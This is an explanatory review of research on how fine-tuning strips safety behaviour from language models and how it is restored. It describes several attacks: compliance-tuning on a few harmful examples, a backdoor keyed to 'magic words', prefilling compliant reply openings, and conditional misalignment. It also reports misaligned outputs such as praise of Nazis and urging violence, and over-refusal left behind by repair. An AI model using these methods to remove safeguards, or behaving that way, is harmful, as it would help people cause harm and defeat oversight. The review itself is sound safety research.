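# Reversibility and relapse of disposition changes caused by fine-tuning in language models

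## Fine-tuning, dispositions and the two readings of their fragility

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. AI companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous ones, and their customers fine-tune that assistant again for their own work. Fine-tuning can also damage the assistant. Ten bad examples can make it willing to answer nearly any harmful request, and a few thousand samples of insecure code can lead it to suggest violence to someone who asked how to make money quickly. Such damage is often easy to undo, at least on the tests researchers usually run, but researchers disagree about why.

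In these cases, fine-tuning changes a *disposition*, which is what a model tends to do across many prompts, as opposed to what it is able to do. For example, an assistant that refuses to help a burglar may still be able to explain how locks work. Fine-tuning can change its tendency to refuse while barely affecting that ability.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of books, web pages and code. The product, a *base model*, will continue any text but has no settled habit of helping people. Post-training supplies the habit, and usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts x with the answers y they would like to see, and adjust the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise

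−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

which simply makes the desired answers more probable. When the examples are everyday requests with helpful replies, this is *instruction tuning*.

*Preference training* uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, a second model fitted to human ratings scores them, and training reinforces those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no second model to score answers. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Safety training* applies the same methods to harmful requests, with refusals as the desired answers.

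Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so many experiments use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). Training keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give the new weights, W + BA. The rank of this correction (the width of the thin side) is often 32 or less, and rank one is enough to produce some of the effects described below.

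### Refusal loss and emergent misalignment

*Refusal loss*, the simpler kind of damage, occurs when a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests that it used to decline. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first demonstrations in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, using the company's own service, for less than 20 cents. On a separate set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered in full rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five weight updates on ten examples, and to 80.3% with fifty examples.

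Fine-tuning made models more harmful even when the training data contained no harmful content. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations in which the assistant took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", with no offensive content, raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested that this smaller increase could occur because the model forgets its safety training or because training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

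Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment* in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow coding task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. Outside programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A Springer Nature summary in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that it gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

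The controls are more informative than the 20% figure because they show that the vulnerable code cannot be the whole cause. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The answers in those educational examples were identical to those in the original insecure-code examples, and only the requests differed.

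Other groups have reproduced the result. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four model families on the insecure code and had GPT-4o grade their answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 and GPT-4o from 93.2 to 67.7, while secure code left both scores roughly unchanged. In the open-weight model Qwen3, secure code lowered the score to 82.1 and insecure code lowered it to 61.0, so part of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from bad advice on health, law or car maintenance than from insecure code, so the effect doesn't depend on training on code.

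Papers sometimes conflate two kinds of damage, refusal loss and emergent misalignment. A model with refusal loss complies with malicious requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model responds maliciously to innocent ones.

### Two rates, and what they can miss

The usual measure of refusal loss is the *harmful-compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers often call it the attack success rate. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests across 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only answers graded 5.

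Emergent misalignment calls for a *misalignment rate*: the share of answers to harmless open questions that a judge scores as coherent but misaligned. The standard set has eight questions, among them "How do I make a quick buck?" and an invitation to make one wish. Researchers sample many answers to each, and a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. By the convention that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, take over from the original work, an answer counts as coherent above 50 and as misaligned below 30:

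misalignment rate = (answers with coherence > 50 and alignment < 30) ÷ (answers with coherence > 50)

The coherence condition is there because fine-tuning can break a model and make it produce gibberish, which isn't evidence of malice. Other papers use different criteria. Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and a stricter grader, so models that score 20% in different papers may not be equally bad.

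More seriously, the eight standard questions sample very little of what a model does. Domingues and colleagues built a test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, and used it across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same rate on the standard questions misbehaved in quite different ways on this test.

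A model that rarely misbehaves on standard questions may do so far more often when a prompt contains a particular cue. Qi and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained such a model by mixing 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples that each contained three "magic words". The model answered 4.2% of plain harmful requests and 63.3% of the same requests with the words added. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such cues can also arise without anyone planting them, in models that pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. A repaired model that scores 0% on the standard questions therefore still needs to be tested on other prompts.

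### The thin-layer reading

On the *thin-layer reading*, safety training adds a shallow control over a model's outputs and leaves what lies beneath unchanged. This reading comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports their claim that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only selects the format in which it talks to people. Zhou's group fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to an expert's answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges found the model's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

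That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods can achieve part of what alignment does, not that alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* adds that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters could argue from the small number of examples needed, the small number of parameters changed or the success of clever prompts without establishing that these measure the same thing.

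*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) gives a more exact version of this idea, specific to safety. It calls alignment *shallow* when the alignment changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced the base version, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that refusals usually continue as refusals, so safety training needs to supply little beyond the opening.

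When researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from nearly never. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the models' output most in the early tokens, and the harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. These weaknesses arise because people rarely write training examples that start to help with a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have said later.

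Changes to training can reduce this shallowness. Qi and colleagues deepened the effect by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of training, and its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

In these experiments, "thin" refers to position in the reply. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for thinness inside the network, and one of their tests was to reverse the fine-tuning. Their main models were tiny. One learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly a's. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings designed to contain exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer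 by counting the a's as before and adding one. A model that does this computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is the small addition, which the researchers call a *wrapper*.

They detected the original ability in several ways. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old counting and impaired the new. A simple linear readout could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. They also used *reverse fine-tuning*, which trains the model again on its original task and counts the steps until the ability returns. If the ability returns quickly, they argue, fine-tuning never meaningfully altered it.

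The baseline for how quickly the old ability revived was a model that had learned to count b's from the start and had to learn to count a's afresh. It needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. When pretraining had included plenty of b's, the old ability came back in 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included few, which is the case that produced the wrapper, revival took about 3,000 steps. That is a real advantage over learning from nothing, but a smaller one than the word "revival" suggests.

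They repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. The pretraining data included stories with a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models in three ways meant to remove twists, then used reverse fine-tuning to try to bring the twists back.

| Share of stories with a twist, by steps of reverse fine-tuning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by filtering twists out of the data | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
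| Removed by filtering plus randomised instructions | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed by filtering plus mixed instructions | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, since both start at 12%. The model that had once written twists was well ahead after 30 steps but had lost its lead by 3,000. The numbers are noisy (one row goes from 88% to 50% and back up). They also measure an ability in a very small model, so applying the result to the dispositions of a large assistant requires further argument.

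Giordani reads emergent misalignment as erosion, in which training on insecure code wears away the safety training and the base model's behavior returns. He compared three versions of one Qwen model on a sample answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The base and misaligned versions gave it similar, fairly high probabilities, while the safety-trained version suppressed it. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this reading less well. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had little refusal training to erode. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, however, and that training could also erode.

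### The switchable-character reading

The rival account holds that, to predict the novels, speeches and forum quarrels in its pretraining data, a model must represent the people in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, argue that a base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They present this as an old idea that they are naming and testing.

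In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats training as evidence. Pretraining leaves a probability distribution over characters c that the Assistant might be. Each training example, a prompt x with an answer y, raises the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowers the rest. As Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than the average programmer to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training a model on that behaviour makes it more likely to act like such characters in other ways too. Someone who writes the same code for a security class is being helpful, which fits the result of the educational control. Wang and colleagues also report a feature inside GPT-4o that tracks morally dubious characters and partly controls the misbehaviour.

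The *switchable-character reading* is a more specific version of this, in which a model holds several coherent characters and fine-tuning changes which one is active. Marks and colleagues claim less. They do not claim that the Assistant is a single character that stays consistent in every context, since the distribution remains after training and the prompt can still shift it. They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

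Costa and Vicente suspect that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, as if it could now play its characters only as caricatures. They call this *persona-model collapse* and think it may occur alongside a change of character.

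Both readings trace most of the raw material for a model's behavior to pretraining, but they differ on what later training does with it. In the first, later training adds a control on top of that material, and in the second, it selects which persona the model adopts.

### What a reversal experiment can ask

*Restoration* here means any intervention that brings back the earlier, safer behaviour, and *realignment* means restoration by further training. Experimenters can measure how many examples, training steps or changed weights restoration requires, but a small number is hard to interpret without a comparison like Jain's. The relevant quantity is *savings*, which is how much less training a behaviour needs the second time than the first. Quick restoration can also be an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment that looked almost instant was largely a by-product of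 differences in response length.

Restoring the original disposition through retraining might require examples that correct the specific fault, or ordinary good answers on another subject might be enough. Restoring it with a prompt or an edit to the weights requires no retraining.

Any repair method may leave some misbehaviour behind, most likely *conditional misalignment*, which appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. Detecting it requires testing well beyond the questions on which the repair succeeded.

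The final question is whether a lost disposition returns. *Relapse* is the return of a misaligned disposition after its removal. *Spontaneous return* is the reappearance of lost safety behaviour during later training that does not teach it. Either might be a case of *rebound*, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move quickly back toward the behaviour of an earlier training stage. The direction in which a model rebounds may depend on which stage had the stronger effect on it.

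## Restoring lost refusals with a few safety examples

A chat model that has lost its refusals in fine-tuning can get them back with very little further training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, needed only ten examples in some cases and offer a theory of why so few were enough. They used three versions each of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One version was the developer's release, and the other two had extra training, one on 256 harmful requests and one on about 10,000, each request paired with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o.

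They then fine-tuned every version on 100 to 5,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca or a similar dataset, Dolly. None of this data contained a harmful request or a refusal. Afterwards they put the 330 harmful requests of Qi and colleagues (2023) to each model and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. For Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, the harmful-compliance rates were:

| Version of Llama | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 with LoRA | 5,000 with LoRA |
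|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely weakened refusals in all three versions, and extra safety training gave little protection. The version with 256 extra safety examples complied with no requests at first but ended up worse than the model as released, and the version with 10,000 still complied with more than half of the requests. Qwen did about as badly, complying with 64% to 72%. Under full fine-tuning, increasing the number of harmless examples from 100 to 5,000 changed little, so most of the damage happens within the first 100. LoRA slowed the loss of refusals but did not stop it.

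Some earlier researchers attributed the loss of refusals to a minority of harmless-looking examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted with it least. The rate still rose above 52% in every version of Llama, so conflicting examples worsen the loss but aren't necessary for it.

Repairing the damage took much less training than causing it. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% in both model families, and after 5,000 examples, fifty were enough. Under the paper's listed training settings, the ten-example repair amounts to about 10 weight updates, compared with 25 for the damage, and the fifty-example repair to about 35, compared with 1,250. The repairs also used a learning rate one fifth as high.

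The repair restored the model's refusals but not its general competence. Llama with 256 extra safety examples scored 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, before full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and 30.6% after it. Guessing would score about 25%. The fifty safety examples raised the score only to 32.7%. The LoRA models are a clearer test of the repair, because the same version still scored 64.5% after 5,000 examples and 65.6% after repair. The repair itself caused a marked drop only in reading comprehension, where the fully fine-tuned versions with 10,000 safety examples lost 11 points (Llama) and 13 points (Qwen).

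### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the number of safety examples needed to restore refusals to one. They also did more damage first, by fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. To repair it, they trained for ten passes on one short exchange in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines.

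| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The result held after 1,000 harmful examples, and also when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a criminal answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten for GPT-4.1, which lowered the rate from 12.4% back to 0%.

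The researchers chose the "one example" from 256 candidates. They searched for the one that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original model's without changing its answers on the customer's task. Someone without the original model could not run that search. The choice of example also affected the result on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a refusal about malware left the rate at 16.4%, one about illegal activity left it at 0.6%, and three general refusals left it between 0% and 0.3%.

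### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues think a few safety examples can restore refusals because fine-tuning damages little. They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training then connects those representations to refusals. They call this connection *routing*. On their account, fine-tuning disturbs the routing near the output but leaves the representations intact. This is a version of the thin-layer reading, and it resembles what other researchers call spurious forgetting, in which a model appears to have lost something it still has.

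Their first evidence is geometric. They took one block of weights b at a time (a single matrix in a single layer) and asked how strongly small changes to it would affect refusals. For a harmful request xᵢ and a refusal yᵢ, the gradient gᵢ = ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) records how the log-probability of the refusal responds to each weight in the block. Averaging over N = 100 requests gives the *empirical Fisher matrix*:

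F_b = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The *sharpness* of the block is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ_max. It matters because a small change Δθ to the weights of a safety-trained model should shift its refusal behaviour by roughly ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, so a step of length α in the most sensitive direction should shift it by about ½ λ_max α². If sharpness is high, a tiny step in at least one direction does a lot of harm.

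Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does. The extra training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block. In a comparison model trained on the science questions, sharpness for those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

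It's not clear that this explains the damage. The safety-trained model was in a flat region when fine-tuning began, and by the formula above such a region should tolerate small changes. The high sharpness appeared only afterwards, so it could be a symptom of the lost refusals. The calculation uses refusals as fixed targets, and the gradient shrinks when a model is already nearly certain to give the target answer. Safety training would therefore lower the measured sharpness and losing refusals would raise it, whichever layers were responsible. But this doesn't easily account for the middle layers, where sharpness kept falling, so the measurement still gives some information about where the damage occurred.

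As a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned with ASAM, a method that steers towards flat regions, to see whether refusals would survive. After 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM reduced the harmful-compliance rate sharply in the Qwen version with 256 safety examples, from 72.4% to 18.7%, but only slightly in the matching Llama version, from 85.7% to 77.6%.

### Reading and replacing the last layer

The second line of evidence comes from the model's activations. A *logit lens* takes the internal state after some intermediate layer and decodes it as if it were the final one, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues applied it to the first word of the reply. They compared the highest score among a set of refusal words with the highest among a set of compliance words:

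margin at layer ℓ = (best refusal score) − (best compliance score)

In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so refusal never overtook it. I would have expected this to be the least persuasive evidence for routing, since it concerns a single word, but it at least shows that fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal.

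To test whether the last layers cause the change, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the safety-trained and the damaged model on the same request, copied the internal state after one layer from the first model into the second, and let the second finish its computation. They measured the effect as

effect = (patched margin − damaged margin) ÷ (safety-trained margin − damaged margin)

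so that 1 means full restoration. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

The 96.9% restoration is less impressive than it sounds, because a patch at the final layer would restore nearly all refusals wherever the damage had occurred. Only a normalisation step and the read-out into words come after that layer, so copying in the safety-trained model's final state almost completely determines the damaged model's answer. The weaker restoration from patches at earlier layers is more informative, because it means that the damaged model's later layers could still turn the safety-trained model's state towards compliance.

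### Starting the reply with a refusal

Guo and colleagues also restored many refusals without any training, by making each reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on 100 examples had weakened the models' refusals, this cut the harmful-compliance rate from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama version trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the version trained with 10,000. They reason that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

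But the same method worked on the base version of Llama-2-7B in the experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), so it doesn't depend on surviving safety training. The difference between the two Llama versions is better evidence that some safety training survived. They had the same origin and the same fine-tuning, yet the opening removed 59% of harmful answers in one and 96% in the other. The version with more safety training had apparently retained more of its effect, even though both had lost most of their refusals on the ordinary test.

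### Would a model without safety training learn as quickly?

Every model repaired so far had safety training before it lost its refusals. If the effects of that training persist after the refusals are lost, a model that never had safety training should need many more examples to learn to refuse. Guo and colleagues did not test such a model, since the developer had already safety-trained even their "as released" versions.

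The closest thing to a control is an older experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which started from base models, including the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals. Without safety examples, LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce the average harm score, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses much the same method, with 1,000 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones.

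Comparing ten safety examples with 500 is biased against the model without earlier safety training, because Bianchi and colleagues mixed their 500 refusals with thousands of examples that taught the model to comply. Refusals made up only 2.4% of their data, whereas the repair experiments trained on refusals alone. The models and measures also differed. Bianchi and colleagues report a harm score from 0 to 4, which doesn't convert into a harmful-compliance rate. A proper control would teach a base model to follow instructions without showing it any refusals, then train it on the same ten safety examples. If its harmful-compliance rate also dropped to 0%, fast repair would not be evidence that earlier safety training had survived.

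It might drop a long way. In the single-example experiment, Mistral and Qwen ended up complying less than they had before the damage. If the example had only uncovered the old safety training, their compliance should have returned to its old level, so the example probably also taught them some new reluctance.

Zhang, He and colleagues' explanation of their result doesn't require the original safety training to have survived either, because it rests on how similar refusals are to one another. They decomposed the gradient from a refusal example into separate directions and found that the 20 strongest held 86% to 95% of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values), depending on the model. They then compared the gradients of single general refusals with the average gradient of all 256 candidates. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means that the main directions coincide. One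 refusal thus pushes the model in much the same direction as hundreds do. They measured this in chat models that already had safety training, so whether it holds in a base model is an open question.

### A zero that could mean refusing everything

A model that refused every request would also have a harmful-compliance rate of 0%. Such blanket refusal is a real danger when the repair data consists entirely of refusals. In the milder form, which researchers call *over-refusal*, a model declines harmless requests, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, because they resemble harmful ones.

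Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 safety examples gave overly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. This happened even though ordinary examples outnumbered refusals ten to one.

Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, and Zhang, He and colleagues mainly tested their models on the fine-tuning task and general benchmarks. Such tests would reveal a model that refused everything, at least where it has to write out an answer, but not one that refused only some harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill weeds. Harmfulness judges would also miss this problem, because a needless refusal is safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) makes this point about LlamaGuard-3, a widely used judge, and reports that it usually understated over-refusal in fine-tuned models compared with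 a simple search for refusal phrases.

Ten examples may well be too few to cause much over-refusal, since Bianchi and colleagues saw the problem grow with the amount of safety data. But their result may not apply to training that makes ten passes over a single refusal, or five passes over ten refusals. Testing the model on a few hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would settle the question with little effort.

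### Six ways to realign a model

Repair looks harder in a broader comparison. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged four chat models with six fine-tuning methods, then tried all six as repairs on two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the methods train the model to imitate example answers: LoRA, its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal activations. The other two, DPO and ORPO, are preference methods. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

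The researchers used 390 harmful questions with compliant answers to cause the damage, and either 950 examples from one public safety dataset or 500 from another to repair it. They then asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions and measured the share of its answers that at least two of three judge models classified as unsafe.

DPO was generally the best method for restoring Llama's safety, except when fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA had weakened it. It also reduced general ability the most. The researchers suggest that DPO generalises better because the model learns which of two answers is safer, whereas a model trained by imitation can overfit to the wording of the safe answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

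The choice of data mattered at least as much as the method. When LoRA or its variants had damaged Llama models, repairing them with any of these methods or IA3 on the smaller dataset lowered the unsafe share by at most 20 percentage points. One LoRA repair also cut a Llama model's average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers attribute most of this drop to the model no longer following the required answer format.

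The kind of example used probably explains much of why 500 examples did so little when ten, or even one, had been enough elsewhere. Guo and colleagues and Zhang, He and colleagues trained on explicit refusals. In preference datasets, the preferred answer is only guaranteed to be *less* harmful than the rejected one. Bianchi and colleagues had already avoided the smaller dataset's source for this reason, citing an example in which the assistant is asked about the best time to rob a shop and replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from shops. The number of examples needed to restore refusals is therefore a poor measure of how deep the damage went, unless the examples are of the same kind.

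Realignment can backfire, as it did with Gemma. The original model gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the questions, and damaging it with LoRA raised this to just 9%. Only ORPO severely damaged its safety, raising the figure to 80%. Gemma models that had resisted the damage became less safe when they were realigned with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO. A company that realigns every third-party model as a precaution could therefore make safe models less safe. Repairs also became less effective over several rounds of damage and repair.

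Gemma also complicates the claim that refusals remain inside the model after fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to one violent request. After LoRA training, the late layers still produced words of apology, much as in the original model. After ORPO, harmful words replaced them from layer 30 of 42 onwards. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the signal Guo and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning may not survive a deliberate attack.

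### Whether restored refusals hold beyond the first words

A repaired model may refuse a plain request but still continue a compliant answer that has already been started. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* by fine-tuning safety-trained models on Dolly, repairing them, and then giving them the opening of a compliant answer to continue.

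Their repair was far more elaborate than ten refusals. It first trained the damaged model to match the original's output probabilities on mathematics problems. It then used 330 harmful request-and-answer pairs to find words that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one did, and penalised the model for favouring them. During this second stage the model also learned from a "teacher" that exaggerated the effect of safety training:

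teacher scores = 1.2 × safety-trained scores − 0.2 × base scores

Fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 1.0%. However, when the answer already began with compliant words, the repaired model gave harmful answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. The repair therefore restored roughly the original protection, which was already weak against compliant openings.

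SaLoRA and Safe LoRA restrict fine-tuning so that it interferes less with safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the rates of harmful answers to plain requests at 8.1% and 11.0%, but when the reply started with a compliant opening, the rates were 69.3% and 73.4%, well above the undamaged model's. A model can therefore look nearly intact on plain requests after losing much of its resistance later in the reply. Ten explicit refusals mostly teach a model how to begin a reply, and Guo and colleagues did not test how their repaired models continue a reply that someone else has started.

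## Restoring emergently misaligned models with a little correct data

Researchers restored lost refusals by training models on examples of refusals. Fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment even when the data doesn't include the behaviour being corrected. For example, a model that suggests violence to someone short of money may stop after brief fine-tuning on secure Python code or sound advice about nosebleeds.

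In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Well over 10% of its answers to their 44 test prompts were misaligned. They then trained it further in batches of four examples. Secure code lowered the misalignment rate to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, within 35 steps. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

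The paper's figures for the number of repair examples are inconsistent. Thirty-five steps of four examples make 140, but the paper gives 120 in the same sentence and 200 in a summary table. A shorter account of the same work, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples, which matches four examples per step. The paper probably paired the example count for step 30 with step 35. Whether the count was 120 or 140, the repair used about 2% as many examples as the fine-tuning that misaligned the model. The gap is smaller in weight updates. At the researchers' default of 64 examples per update, the misaligning fine-tuning took at most about 94 updates, compared with 30 to 35 for the repair.

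This result is more informative than the quick return of refusals because of the content of the repair data. Ten refusals might teach a model to refuse even if nothing remained of its safety training. But 120 samples of secure code contain no guidance on what to do as ruler of the world, so the model's improved answer to that question must draw on something it already had. That could be its safety training or just its pretraining. In ordinary text, people who give competent help seldom praise dictators, so a model might infer from competent answers that their author is decent. Training a base model on the same secure code and asking it the same 44 questions would help to separate these explanations.

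### What the repair left behind

Wang and colleagues also used 179 prompts to track a broader set of behaviours while they retrained the model on secure code. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some took far longer than 35 steps, and some had not returned to baseline after 180 steps. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on secure code, because fine-tuning of any kind increases some faults, such as hallucination. The remaining gap is therefore more likely to come from the insecure code than from fine-tuning in general.

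The model, originally fine-tuned to write insecure code, was less likely to do so after training on correct code than after training on health advice. The researchers suggest that correct code reverses what the model learned, while data from another domain mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code. A coding assistant repaired with health advice could therefore behave well in conversation but still write insecure code.

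They limit their claim to this type of emergent misalignment, with good reason. Harmless human-written data made one of their models, a version of GPT-4o without refusal training, more misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still misbehave under a coding prompt after this kind of repair. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that further training can misalign a repaired model again.

### Whether the subject of the data matters

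*Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, a LessWrong post by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, describes an early independent attempt at repair, made in the final week of a training course. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers, after which it produced answers calling humans "incomplete, flawed creations" and attributing *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse. They then trained it on questions and answers made from optimistic essays about AI, on the theory that models learn how AIs behave partly from text about them. Four passes through this data returned both factual errors and misalignment on the eight standard questions to roughly their original levels.

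A reader commented that text unrelated to AI might have worked equally well, because the last round of training could have made the model forget the dangerous advice without teaching it anything about good AIs. The reader was probably right that the optimism was unnecessary, since secure code and health advice worked on GPT-4o. Forgetting is harder to rule out because all of these repairs used good answers, and we don't know what the same amount of neutral text would have done.

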